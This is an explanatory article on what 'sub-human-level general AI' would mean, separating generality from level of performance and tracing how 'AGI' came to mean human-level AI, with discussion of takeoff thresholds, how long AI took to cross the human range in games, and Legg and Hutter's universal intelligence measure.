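# Sub-human-level general AI: what the term means, how it differs from artificial general intelligence, and how AI companies use the labels

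## What would "sub-human-level general AI" mean?

Sub-human-level general AI is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that can do many different kinds of task but does most of them worse than some stated group of humans. The phrase is a description, not an established technical term, and AI companies rarely use it. They talk instead about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which now usually means a general system at or above human level on most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree over whether a system that is broad but below human level already has general intelligence. Some of the disagreement is about the machines themselves, but a fair amount arises because "general" and "human-level" each have several meanings.

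### Generality and level

Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can handle or learn. Level is how well it performs on a task, usually compared with some group of humans. People seldom need to separate the two when they talk about one another, because someone who does well on one set of cognitive questions tends to do well on others, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Psychologists still argue about why. A machine can easily be high in one and low in the other.

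A pocket calculator beats every human at arithmetic but can do nothing else, so its level is very high and its generality is very low. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text from enormous amounts of writing, had high generality but a low level. They would attempt a poem, a summary, a translation or a sum, but often did all four badly. The science writer George Musser used the same two examples in his September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* to argue that level is a second dimension, independent of generality.

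A chess program, like a calculator, can do only a narrow range of tasks. Baum and Villasenor (2023), in *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?*, pointed out that even an extremely strong chess program can't write an essay on the causes of the First World War. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, imagined holding a chessboard up to the camera of a self-driving car. The car could not make a legal move, and the best chess program could not find its way to city hall. However well they perform, both are narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task or a small set of related tasks.

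How well a program chats is a poor guide to how general it is, though, and some early chatbots were narrow. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, from 1966, would reply on any subject but couldn't do anything useful with any of them. It applied simple rules to whatever a person typed, often returning the sentence as a question. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024) reprints a sample in which a user types that her boyfriend made her come here, and ELIZA repeats the remark with a question mark added.

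Many discussions of AI rank all systems on a single scale, with narrow AI at the bottom, human-level general intelligence above it and superintelligence at the top. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject this scale and observe that it ranks a chess program as "subhuman" even though the program wins every game, because it can do so little else. It is clearer to use "sub-human" only for level of performance, so that a system that excels at one task can be both narrow and superhuman.

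Level of performance and generality are separate ideas, but measuring generality requires choosing a level first. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target threshold of performance. A hypothetical system might beat an unskilled person at 80 out of 100 tasks but a skilled person at only 10. The same system would then look broad if the threshold were unskilled performance, but rather narrow if it were skilled performance.

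Sub-human-level general AI is a system that can attempt a wide range of tasks but performs below a stated group of humans on most of them. The definition includes the word "most" because AI systems tend to have a jagged profile, meaning that they are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. A general system could recall facts better than any human and still fit the definition if it performed worse than the stated group on most tasks.

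Sub-human-level general AI has no agreed shorter name. In *Kinds of Minds*, a chapter of a 2007 book, J. Storrs Hall suggested "hypohuman AI", from the Greek for "under", but applied it to most of the AI at the time, which was narrow. In *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks*, a writer on the web forum LessWrong proposed "baby AGI" for a system that can solve new problems well within the human range, even if below the average. The closest to an official term is "Emerging AGI", the lowest AI level for general systems on Google DeepMind's scale.

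### What "general" can mean

On the simplest reading, a system is general if it can do many different tasks. A tester can in principle list the tasks and score each one. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), a paper that sorts definitions of AGI into four families, credits this reading with referring to something observable. It also reports two common complaints about definitions that list abilities, which are that the list is never complete and that a bundle of narrow skills is not obviously the same as general intelligence. The tester must also choose which kinds of tasks to include. Most definitions cover only cognitive (non-physical) tasks, as Morris and colleagues note, so being unable to fry an egg does not count against a system.

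Other writers put more weight on what a system can learn than on what it can already do. The roboticist Murray Shanahan, whose definition Morris and colleagues quote, describes AGI as AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet describes broad generalization as handling a wide category of tasks and environments without further human intervention. By contrast, Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, writes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that a person usually has to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system when its context changes slightly.

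Learning is hard to define. People disagree about whether a language model is learning when it picks up a task from a few examples in the user's request, without any change to the model itself. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises a more formal objection, that no system can be good at learning everything. It relies on a no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that every learning algorithm has the same expected error when averaged over all the relations between inputs and outputs that it might have to learn, with each weighted equally. An algorithm that learns well on some tasks must therefore do worse on others.

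The objection seems right, but it applies only to claims of unlimited generality. Calling a person a general learner doesn't mean that the person could master any table of random numbers. The objection does mean that anyone who says a machine "can learn new tasks" needs to say which tasks.

On another reading, a general system is one that will take any instruction. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call this "instructability" in their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. One of their examples is a request for "equiantonyms", defined in the request as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. A model can attempt this task even though its designers never planned for it. In their view, this extends a system's range from anything in its training data to anything a user can describe. However, a system could meet this standard by attempting every request and still get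 most of the answers wrong.

Some cases count as general on one reading but not on another. A program trained separately on 500 fixed tasks is general by the number of tasks it can do, but it can't learn another. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would class it as narrow because it does only the tasks its engineers foresaw. A new office worker is narrow by the same count, since they can do few of the company's tasks on the first morning, but they can learn nearly all of them within a year.

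None of these readings requires a general intelligence to be able to do everything. Chollet, who takes human cognition as the reference for the word, adds that the result is "general" only in a limited sense. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that most human plans would fail quickly in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and that humans cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. The psychologist Alison Gopnik went further, telling Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, because different problems call for different abilities. Even if Gopnik is right, the word can still be useful as a matter of degree, since a language model has a wider range than a calculator.

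### What "sub-human" can mean

Whether a system is "sub-human" depends on which humans it is compared with. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, argues in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* that people differ so much in any given kind of cognitive work that there is no single human level. For example, a system that translated Portuguese contracts into English clumsily, with errors a professional would catch, would be sub-human compared with working translators but far better than the typical adult, since most adults in the world cannot read Portuguese at all.

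The phrase could mean less capable than every adult. That is a very strong claim, since the system would have to do worse than the least able person in the comparison on most tasks, and few systems in use are that weak. It could also mean less capable than the typical adult, which is probably how most people understand it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses the term "minimal AGI" for the lower edge of AGI, which he puts at about this level. Finally, it could mean less capable than a skilled worker. This reading covers a great many systems, but also most people, because hardly anyone matches a professional outside one or two occupations. The LessWrong post objects on similar grounds to definitions of AGI that require a machine to do anything any human can do, since this would take the abilities of a genius and almost no human being would pass.

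Researchers who build scales compare AI systems with different groups of people. For every level above their lowest, Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill, so for writing in English they count only literate, fluent speakers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The clumsy translator of contracts would rank below the middle among adults who have the relevant skill but would beat nearly everyone in the representative sample, at least in countries where few people read Portuguese.

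### AGI and the other neighbouring labels

AGI commonly means a hypothetical system that would match or exceed humans across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, according to *AGI*, a briefing from the AI evaluation organisation METR. Sub-human-level general AI would handle the same range of tasks but not match humans across them. It could therefore become AGI by getting better at the tasks it can already do.

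Not everyone uses "AGI" that way. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote Goertzel's view that the notion is "not intrinsically tied to any particular characteristics of human beings", so someone who follows Goertzel could consistently call a sub-human general system AGI. Usage has also drifted toward more demanding meanings. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean artificial superintelligence (ASI), or else something about souls and consciousness.

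The labels most likely to cause confusion are these:

| Label | Usual meaning | Human-level standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | A system for one task or a small set of related tasks, however well it performs | No |
| Weak AI | In philosophy, the computer as a tool for studying the mind; loosely, narrow AI | No |
| Strong AI | In philosophy, the claim that a suitably programmed computer is a mind; loosely, AGI | Only in the loose sense |
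| Human-level AI | A system that matches humans, with or without a statement of which humans | Yes |
| AGI | A general system at human level or above on most cognitive tasks | Yes, in most present usage |
| ASI | A general system far above human level across nearly all tasks | Yes, and the system must far exceed it |
| General-purpose AI | A legal and policy term for models that people can use for many tasks | No |

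Many writers use "human-level AI" and "AGI" interchangeably. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy criticised this in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) because it assumes without justification that the two have the same capabilities.

"General-purpose AI" is the closest label to sub-human general AI, though it fits stronger systems equally well. The European Commission quotes the European Union's AI Act, which defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition doesn't measure competence against human performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the same label to current systems and describes what most experts agree they can and cannot do.

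"Strong AI" is the most misleading of the seven terms because it sounds like it describes a system's strength. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, lists it as another name for AGI but notes that some researchers reserve it for machines that experience consciousness. The second use is based on a distinction the philosopher John Searle drew in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, useful for framing and testing hypotheses precisely, and "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things.

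Searle's argument against strong AI shows that the term has little to do with performance. In it, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room and follows rules written in English for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. The answers passed out of the room are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but the person still understands none of it. Searle thought that a computer running a program is in the same position, and said that the argument would apply equally to ELIZA. The room already answers as well as a human, so better performance could not make it strong AI.

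Strong AI also does not have to perform well. Searle allowed that understanding comes in degrees, noting that he understood French less well than English, and German less well still. A slow and limited machine could therefore count as strong AI if it understood anything. The adding machine in his argument is accurate but understands nothing. A sub-human general system's scores on tests of ability therefore would not show whether it has a mind.

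## How did "artificial general intelligence" come to mean human-level AI?

Some people use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a kind of system, one that is general rather than narrow, whether weak or strong. Others use it for a level of performance, and call a machine AGI only once it does about as well as a human. Both uses are nearly as old as the term. The difference mattered little at first because nobody had yet built a general system, weak or strong.

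### Human-level AI before AGI

Researchers wanted machines with human-level intelligence long before anyone used the term AGI. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel et al., 2012) notes that this was arguably the goal of the field's founders in the 1950s. Mainstream researchers moved to specialised problems in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original problem had proved so difficult, according to Wang's online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). "Human-level AI" remained a common name for the original goal.

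In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, proposed an "employment test" for human-level AI to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. To pass Nilsson's test, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and researchers can measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a compilation of definitions going back to 1947, reprints his description.

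The score would be the same whether one machine did all 150 jobs or 150 separate programs did one each. The test therefore measures how much human work machines can do, not how general any of them is. Nilsson argued for building "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, but he saw generality as the best route to the human level, which he defined separately.

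The employment test later became a working definition of AGI itself. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggested making the test concrete with a list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. MIRI conceded that this would be a bit unfair to machines, since probably no single human could pass the exams for any long list of jobs. It also described a revised test, which asks whether machines could do the jobs even if nobody has automated them. One reason for the change was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear.

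### Gubrud's human-brain standard

"Artificial general intelligence" was already defined by comparison with humans in its earliest recorded use, in 1997. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how self-replicating factories and machine intelligence could destabilise relations between military powers. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples included running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

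The standard suited Gubrud's argument about arms races. He thought people had limited the pace of arms races because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. A military economy that ran without people would lose those limits, but only if its machines could replace them. A weaker general system would have mattered much less to his argument.

Gubrud attached the human standard to "advanced" AGI, but that one adjective is weak evidence that he had a less advanced kind in mind, especially since he also wrote "artificial general intelligence" without it when discussing the same dangers. AI researchers did not notice his paper at the time, and the people who made the term popular came up with it independently.

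### A title for a book

Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book of essays on ambitious AI projects and could not settle on a title. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that the working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but liked the alternatives less. He learned of Gubrud's paper only a few years later.

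The inventor Ray Kurzweil already used "strong AI" for roughly the same idea, but Goertzel and Pennachin objected that the term implied existing systems were weak. That seemed wrong for Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion. They also objected that Searle had given the phrase its separate meaning in philosophy. "General intelligence" instead recalled the "g factor", the general mental ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests.

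The book *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) opens with a complaint from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that the field had produced only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". (Goertzel dates the book to 2005 and Wang to 2006.) The book loosely defines AGI as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems they didn't know about when they were created. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* reprints this definition. Neither the definition nor Minsky's complaint, which is about narrowness, mentions a human level.

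Another passage, which IBM quotes in its explainer on AI, does compare AGI to humans. It describes an AGI as able to solve general problems, without being restricted to one domain, "in the same sense that a human can". This could mean that the machine must solve them as well as a human, but it more naturally describes the kind of ability. A ten-year-old, for example, solves problems in the same sense as an adult but gets more of them wrong.

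Although the definition left out the human level, the editors were aiming for it from the beginning. Goertzel later described the book as being about powerful AI "with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond".

A research community soon formed around the book. About 40 researchers attended a workshop in 2006, and annual conferences began in 2008. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel said that many AI researchers had been interested in the subject but kept quiet for fear of damaging their reputations. He also said that he had deliberately not based the effort on earlier discussions of human-level AI, because they tended to tie the goal to one particular method and he wanted the conferences to be open to every method. The new name therefore still referred to the older goal of human-level AI.

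### When AGI could be as weak as a dog

Some early users of the term were willing to apply it to machines well below human level. Peter Voss, who was building a prototype AGI system, wrote a chapter for Goertzel's book while the book was still called "Real AI". In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) defined general intelligence as the ability, in principle, to learn anything. He argued that a system is general because it can acquire knowledge and skills, not because of how much it already knows or can do.

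Voss wrote that the concept covers "lower-level animal-like ability" as well as human intelligence. He described a continuum from responses fixed by an animal's genes, through the flexible learning of a dog, to human learning. He called his own project AGI research even though it aimed for roughly the animal level and left language, abstract thought and formal logic until later.

Voss ordered his continuum by adaptability, so a dog is lower on it than a person partly because it can learn fewer kinds of things. A dog-level AGI would therefore be less general than a person as well as less capable. In his view, it would still be the same kind of system as a human-level AGI, because its abilities would come from learning and not from a programmer writing a new routine for every task.

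Other early definitions also left room for weak systems. In a 2007 chapter that Wang quotes, he and Goertzel wrote that by AGI they meant a system with "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". A system could fit this definition before it had that experience. In their introduction to a later collection, Wang and Goertzel similarly described AGI research as work that treats intelligence as "a general-purpose capability", and said that working out the precise definition was part of the field's job.

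Wang has since distinguished four meanings of the "G". Critics sometimes take it to mean solving all problems, which no AGI researcher has proposed. It can also mean solving all problems that humans can solve, or all problems that any computer could solve. In the fourth sense, which fits Wang's own reasoning system, NARS, the machine only has to be able to *try* to solve any problem that someone can represent to it, so it could qualify even if it failed most of the time. Solving all problems that humans can solve is the most widely accepted meaning, according to Wang, and the one that introduces a human standard.

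Generality was still the main idea in 2011, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the term in a chapter that *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* also quotes. They reported an emerging consensus that generality was what existing AI lacked. Programs had already equalled or beaten humans, but each only in a single restricted domain. On this account, reaching human level in one domain was not enough to make a machine AGI, though it is unclear whether generality alone would have been enough.

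### How the level got into the abbreviation

In 2012, Adams and other AGI researchers made "human-level" part of the abbreviation's meaning, introducing their subject as "human-level artificial general intelligence (henceforth, AGI)". They were writing up a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee, held to plan a route to AGI. Goertzel was one of the twelve authors, as was J. Storrs Hall, who had earlier suggested the term "hypohuman AI" for systems below human level.

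Their reasons were practical. The participants disagreed about how to build AGI and had no clear starting point or agreed destination. They also thought it practically impossible to devise a fine-grained measure of general intelligence, because it varies so much among humans. They could agree on a broad goal, which they took from Nilsson: machines that can learn to do the jobs people do. The plan followed human development from birth to adulthood, with tests along the way as milestones. A machine halfway through would presumably be quite general, perhaps as general as a young child, but it would not yet be AGI as the paper uses the abbreviation.

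The abbreviation was not used very strictly. The final goal was called "full human-level artificial general intelligence", which is redundant if AGI is human-level by definition.

Goertzel's own survey of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), has the same ambiguity. Goertzel wrote in the abstract that "metrics for assessing the achievement of human-level AGI may be relatively straightforward", giving as examples the Turing test and a robot that can graduate from elementary school or university. He considered measures of partial progress more controversial. The phrase "human-level AGI" suggests that AGI could also exist at other levels, since otherwise "human-level" would be redundant. But Goertzel does not say this in the abstract, where he describes the field's aim as general intelligence "comparable to, and ultimately perhaps greater than, that of human beings".

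*From here to AGI*, a roadmap by Goertzel and Yu from the same year, leans toward the other meaning. It plans a series of less capable applications on the way to human-level AGI and calls them "proto-AGI", which implies that they are not quite AGI yet. Goertzel, who had done more than anyone to spread the term, was therefore using it in both ways at once. This was easy to do while every system in question was either narrow or unfinished.

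Outside this community, AGI was still partly the name of a movement. When Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed experts on the future of AI in 2014, they avoided the term because it might associate their questionnaire with particular groups. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

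By the early 2020s, definitions of AGI routinely included human-level ability. OpenAI's 2018 charter had already gone further, requiring AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2023, Microsoft researchers looking for "sparks" of AGI in the language model GPT-4 defined AGI as broad capabilities of intelligence "at or above human-level". Yann LeCun, then at Meta, had proposed in 2022 to replace the term "AGI" with "human-level AI", because he thought human intelligence was itself very specialised. He wanted to keep the level and drop the generality, the reverse of what Voss had done twenty years earlier.

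### Why Legg settled on the human level

Legg, who had suggested the name, initially defined intelligence without reference to humans. In 2007 he and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure averages an agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate. It applies to agents of any ability, and human level has no special place on its scale.

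The average gives more weight to simpler environments, meaning those that a shorter computer program can describe. The length of that program depends on the computer it runs on, so the weights change with the choice of reference machine. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 podcast interview with Patel, Legg called the choice of machine an unresolved part of the problem. The measure is also impossible to compute exactly.

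Since the choice was free, Legg thought it most natural to favour the environments that humans live in and to use human intelligence as the reference point. People know what human intelligence is like, that it is possible, and that machines with the same abilities would transform the economy. He told Patel that AGI "by its definition is about generality", but immediately added that a machine must be able to do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do, and called this "the bar".

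The test he proposed makes the two ideas hard to separate. Testers would first compare the machine with people on a broad set of cognitive tasks. They would then search for things that people can typically do and the machine cannot, and would accept it as AGI only when they could no longer find any. Because the threshold is human performance, a machine that wrote poor summaries would not count as fully general, even though it could attempt the task.

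This is a reasonable way to decide whether a machine can match people, but it is much less useful for describing machines that can't. A system that attempted every task and did each one slightly worse than a typical person would fail them all. A pocket calculator would fail nearly all of them too, even though the two systems are very different.

### "From AGI to ASI"

By 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind used "AGI" to mean human-level AGI unless they said otherwise. *From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, defines the unqualified term as "shorthand for *human-level* artificial general intelligence". The report describes this as a system roughly as intelligent as a single human, or more concretely one that reaches the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

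Like the 2012 definition, this one shortens a four-part description to "AGI", which stands for only part of it. The full phrase still treats "human-level" as an addition to general intelligence, but a reader who sees only "AGI" can't tell that "human-level" is part of the definition.

Genewein and colleagues use Legg and Hutter's measure to argue that intelligence is a continuum, with nothing special happening at the human level. They say they therefore don't need an exact threshold, but they do need to specify which humans they mean, because better tools and education keep raising what people can do. They point out that, in the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. They rule this out by setting AGI at roughly the median performance of individual humans today.

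They also describe current models as already superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" to count as AGI, so they expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks. Someone who measures generality by the range of tasks a system can attempt would be more likely to call the same systems general already, but worse than people at some tasks.

### From human level to superintelligence

Agüera y Arcas has remarked that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, and at least one published definition fits his remark. A passage in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, treats "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same thing, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive abilities of humans" in all relevant domains. Bostrom used very similar wording in 2014 to define superintelligence alone. One article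 can't show how common this usage is.

Treating AGI and superintelligence as the same thing ignores a large gap between them. Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence at a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Their AGI only has to match one median person. They place a system that performs at expert level across a broad set of tasks between the two.

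The early AGI researchers expected machines to pass the human level eventually, but they didn't think this would make them a different kind of machine. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser in 2026. He seems right about the scale of possible minds, where nothing suggests that humans are at the top or any natural boundary. Legg's reasons for using the human level are still good, because they concern its importance to people, which doesn't depend on where it falls on that scale.

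### Is "sub-human AGI" a contradiction?

Whether "sub-human AGI" makes sense depends on which of these meanings of AGI the speaker has in mind. If someone built the machine Voss was aiming at, which could learn a wide range of new tasks about as well as a dog, it would be an AGI in Voss's sense, and "sub-human" would simply describe its level of ability. Under the definition in *From AGI to ASI*, the phrase is a contradiction, because the definition requires at least human-level ability. A speaker who uses AGI to mean superintelligence would not apply the term even to a machine that matched a typical person at everything.

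The contradiction in "sub-human AGI" also depends on using the same group of humans as the standard for both "sub-human" and "AGI". A machine that just reached the median human level would be AGI by Genewein and colleagues' definition, but someone comparing it with skilled professionals could still fairly call it sub-human AGI.

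## Can a system be general and still well below human level?

It is probably possible to build a machine that is general but well below human level, though whether "sub-human AGI" is a contradiction depends on how AGI is defined. Nobody has shown that a mind must perform at human level before it can learn a wide range of things, and two formal measures of machine intelligence clearly allow for a system that is general but weak. It is harder to say how general a weak system is, because the answer can change with the passing score.

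### Why breadth and human level might come apart

A spider builds its web by instinct, whereas people have to learn to knit, read a tide table or land an aeroplane, and most could learn all three. Humans are the only species we know of that can learn so many unrelated skills, so it is natural to assume that the ability to learn many skills and roughly human-level performance go together.

Humans are the only known example of general intelligence, so nobody can tell from them alone whether a general system must be near human level. Evolution also gave humans many abilities for particular purposes, such as walking, throwing and outwitting one another, and a mind may not need any of these to learn widely. A machine could in principle have the wide learning ability and less of everything else. It might learn some chemistry, some tax law and some Finnish, all slowly and rather badly. It need not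 resemble a child or any other kind of person, since it would not be a variation on a human mind.

Specialised programs have played the board game Go better than any human, although some people once expected that this would require general intelligence. Since they were wrong about that link between performance and generality, it would be rash to assume that a system must perform at a high level to be general.

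How similar two tasks are also depends on how a system works. For a self-driving car, avoiding red cars and avoiding blue cars are practically the same task. Playing noughts and crosses and recognising photographs of cats have little in common for most programs, though a broad enough learner might handle both in the same way. Researchers have to build a given machine to find out whether chemistry and Finnish are similar for it.

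This argument is only about what is conceivable. It does not show that anyone could build a weak general mind, or that such a mind would stay weak for more than a few months after someone built it.

### Chimpanzees and the idea of a threshold

The main reason for doubt comes from human evolution. As the LessWrong post *my thoughts on takeoff speeds* summarises it, humans evolved from ape-like ancestors no more capable than chimpanzees, and within a geologically short time they had language, art and science and dominated the world. If a modest change in the brain made the difference, general intelligence may have a threshold, below which an animal has a limited set of skills and above which it can learn to do almost anything. AI might then go from narrow to human level or beyond with very little in between.

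*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that, for all anyone knows, any of a dozen factors could be the missing piece that lets an AI pull away as humanity pulled away from other animals. One candidate is a feedback loop in which AI systems build smarter AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know that there is a critical threshold, and they say their case against building superintelligence does not depend on one.

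The usual reply is that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success rather than scientific ability, and by that standard it is unclear that humans are so far ahead of earlier hominids. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argues that someone who had been selecting for human-like success all along could probably have produced agents with chimpanzee-sized brains. These agents would have been "humanlike but somewhat worse", which is a good description of a sub-human general mind.

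The post *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length a similar argument from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. AI companies, by contrast, select for useful work at every stage. If a broad but mediocre assistant is worth paying for, they have a reason to build one long before they can build a good one.

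AI Impacts suggests that humans' advantage over apes could also lie largely in group intelligence, through innovations such as language, and less in how clever each person is. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that writing, mathematics and scientific reasoning all appeared after the human brain had stopped changing substantially. The large gap between what humans and chimpanzees have achieved could therefore come from a much smaller gap between individual minds.

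Some people who expect a large jump around AGI think general intelligence can't exist in a crude but working form, just as half a word processor is no use for writing letters. AI Impacts reported this view but said it did not understand the reasoning well enough to explain it. It replied that if an ideal AGI would be much smarter than a human, then humans are already a lesser general intelligence that works. This reply seems right, but it doesn't establish how much lesser a general intelligence could be. AI Impacts was not convinced by any argument it had seen for such a jump, but considered the question open.

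Even if there is a real threshold, it would rule out sub-human general AI only if systems reached human-level performance as soon as they could learn a wide range of tasks. The chimpanzee comparison is some evidence that a small change can make a mind much broader. It is weaker evidence that the first broad minds were good at many things, since people had modern brains for a very long time before anyone did algebra.

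### How long AI took to cross the human range

If machine ability grows gradually, machines should spend some time within the human range before they overtake the best humans. AI Impacts has estimated how long this took for several tasks. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* gives about 38 years, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives over 30 years. The organisation's summary page also covers chess and the strategy video game StarCraft. Sorting photographs took the shortest time.

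| Task | Range crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 50 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet photographs | Untrained human to trained human | 3 years |

Progress in Go looks sudden or gradual depending on the period one chooses. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes how a program beat the 18-time world champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. In about six months, Go programs had gone from never having beaten a professional to beating one of the greatest players. Over a longer period, though, they had improved fairly gradually. The same essay says Katja Grace, who worked on the AI Impacts study, found that chess programs took about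 fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best.

The photograph figure shows how much these durations depend on which people represent "human" performance. In the ImageNet task, a player gets five guesses at a picture's category and scores if any of them is right. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people, made up of the group's researchers and a few friends, tried the task. They scored from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%. In 2012 the program AlexNet scored 84.7%, above that median but below the best of the five. The upper human benchmark came from one person who had practised on hundreds of images and scored 94.9%. A program did slightly better in 2015.

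Three years is a rough estimate because it is based on five amateurs at one end of the range and one trained annotator at the other. The estimates for chess, draughts and Go are more reliable because many thousands of people play those games and the players' relative strength is fairly well established.

All of these programs were narrow, so the data can't show directly how a general system would develop, but they do show that "human level" often covers a wide range of ability. A general system must also cross that range separately for each kind of task, possibly at different times. It could sort photographs better than a trained annotator while still playing Go like a beginner. Even if it crossed each range quickly, it could spend a long time below human level on some tasks and above it on others.

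The fifty years that chess programs took to cross the human range are probably a poor guide to the future. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms together increase the effective computing power behind leading AI systems about tenfold each year. Chess programs were improving much more slowly in 1970. A general system could now cross the human range quickly, though it would still spend some time within it.

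### A score with no human mark

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the idea that intelligence comes in degrees into a formula. In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Chess, a maze and a guessing game all fit this pattern. The agent's intelligence is

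Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

where

- π is the agent, described by the probability that it takes each action given everything that has happened so far;
- μ is an environment, described by the probability that it produces each observation and reward given everything that has happened so far;
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1;
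- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment;
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it;
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets, which halves with each extra bit of complexity;
- Υ(π) is the final score.

For example, an environment that takes 5 bits to describe has a weight of 1/32, and one that takes 15 bits has a weight of 1/32,768. Doing well in the simpler environment therefore counts 1,024 times as much.

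Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers, but its fifth is 58. On an intelligence test, 10 is the correct answer because it follows from the simpler rule. An agent that tends to guess the simpler rule will do well in simple environments, which carry most of the weight.

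The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one, and Deep Blue collects little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter compared it with a very crude learner that records what it observed, what it did next and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten, this learner takes the action that has worked best so far after the same observation, and otherwise it acts at random. They argued that the learner would outscore Deep Blue because almost every environment contains some simple pattern it could exploit.

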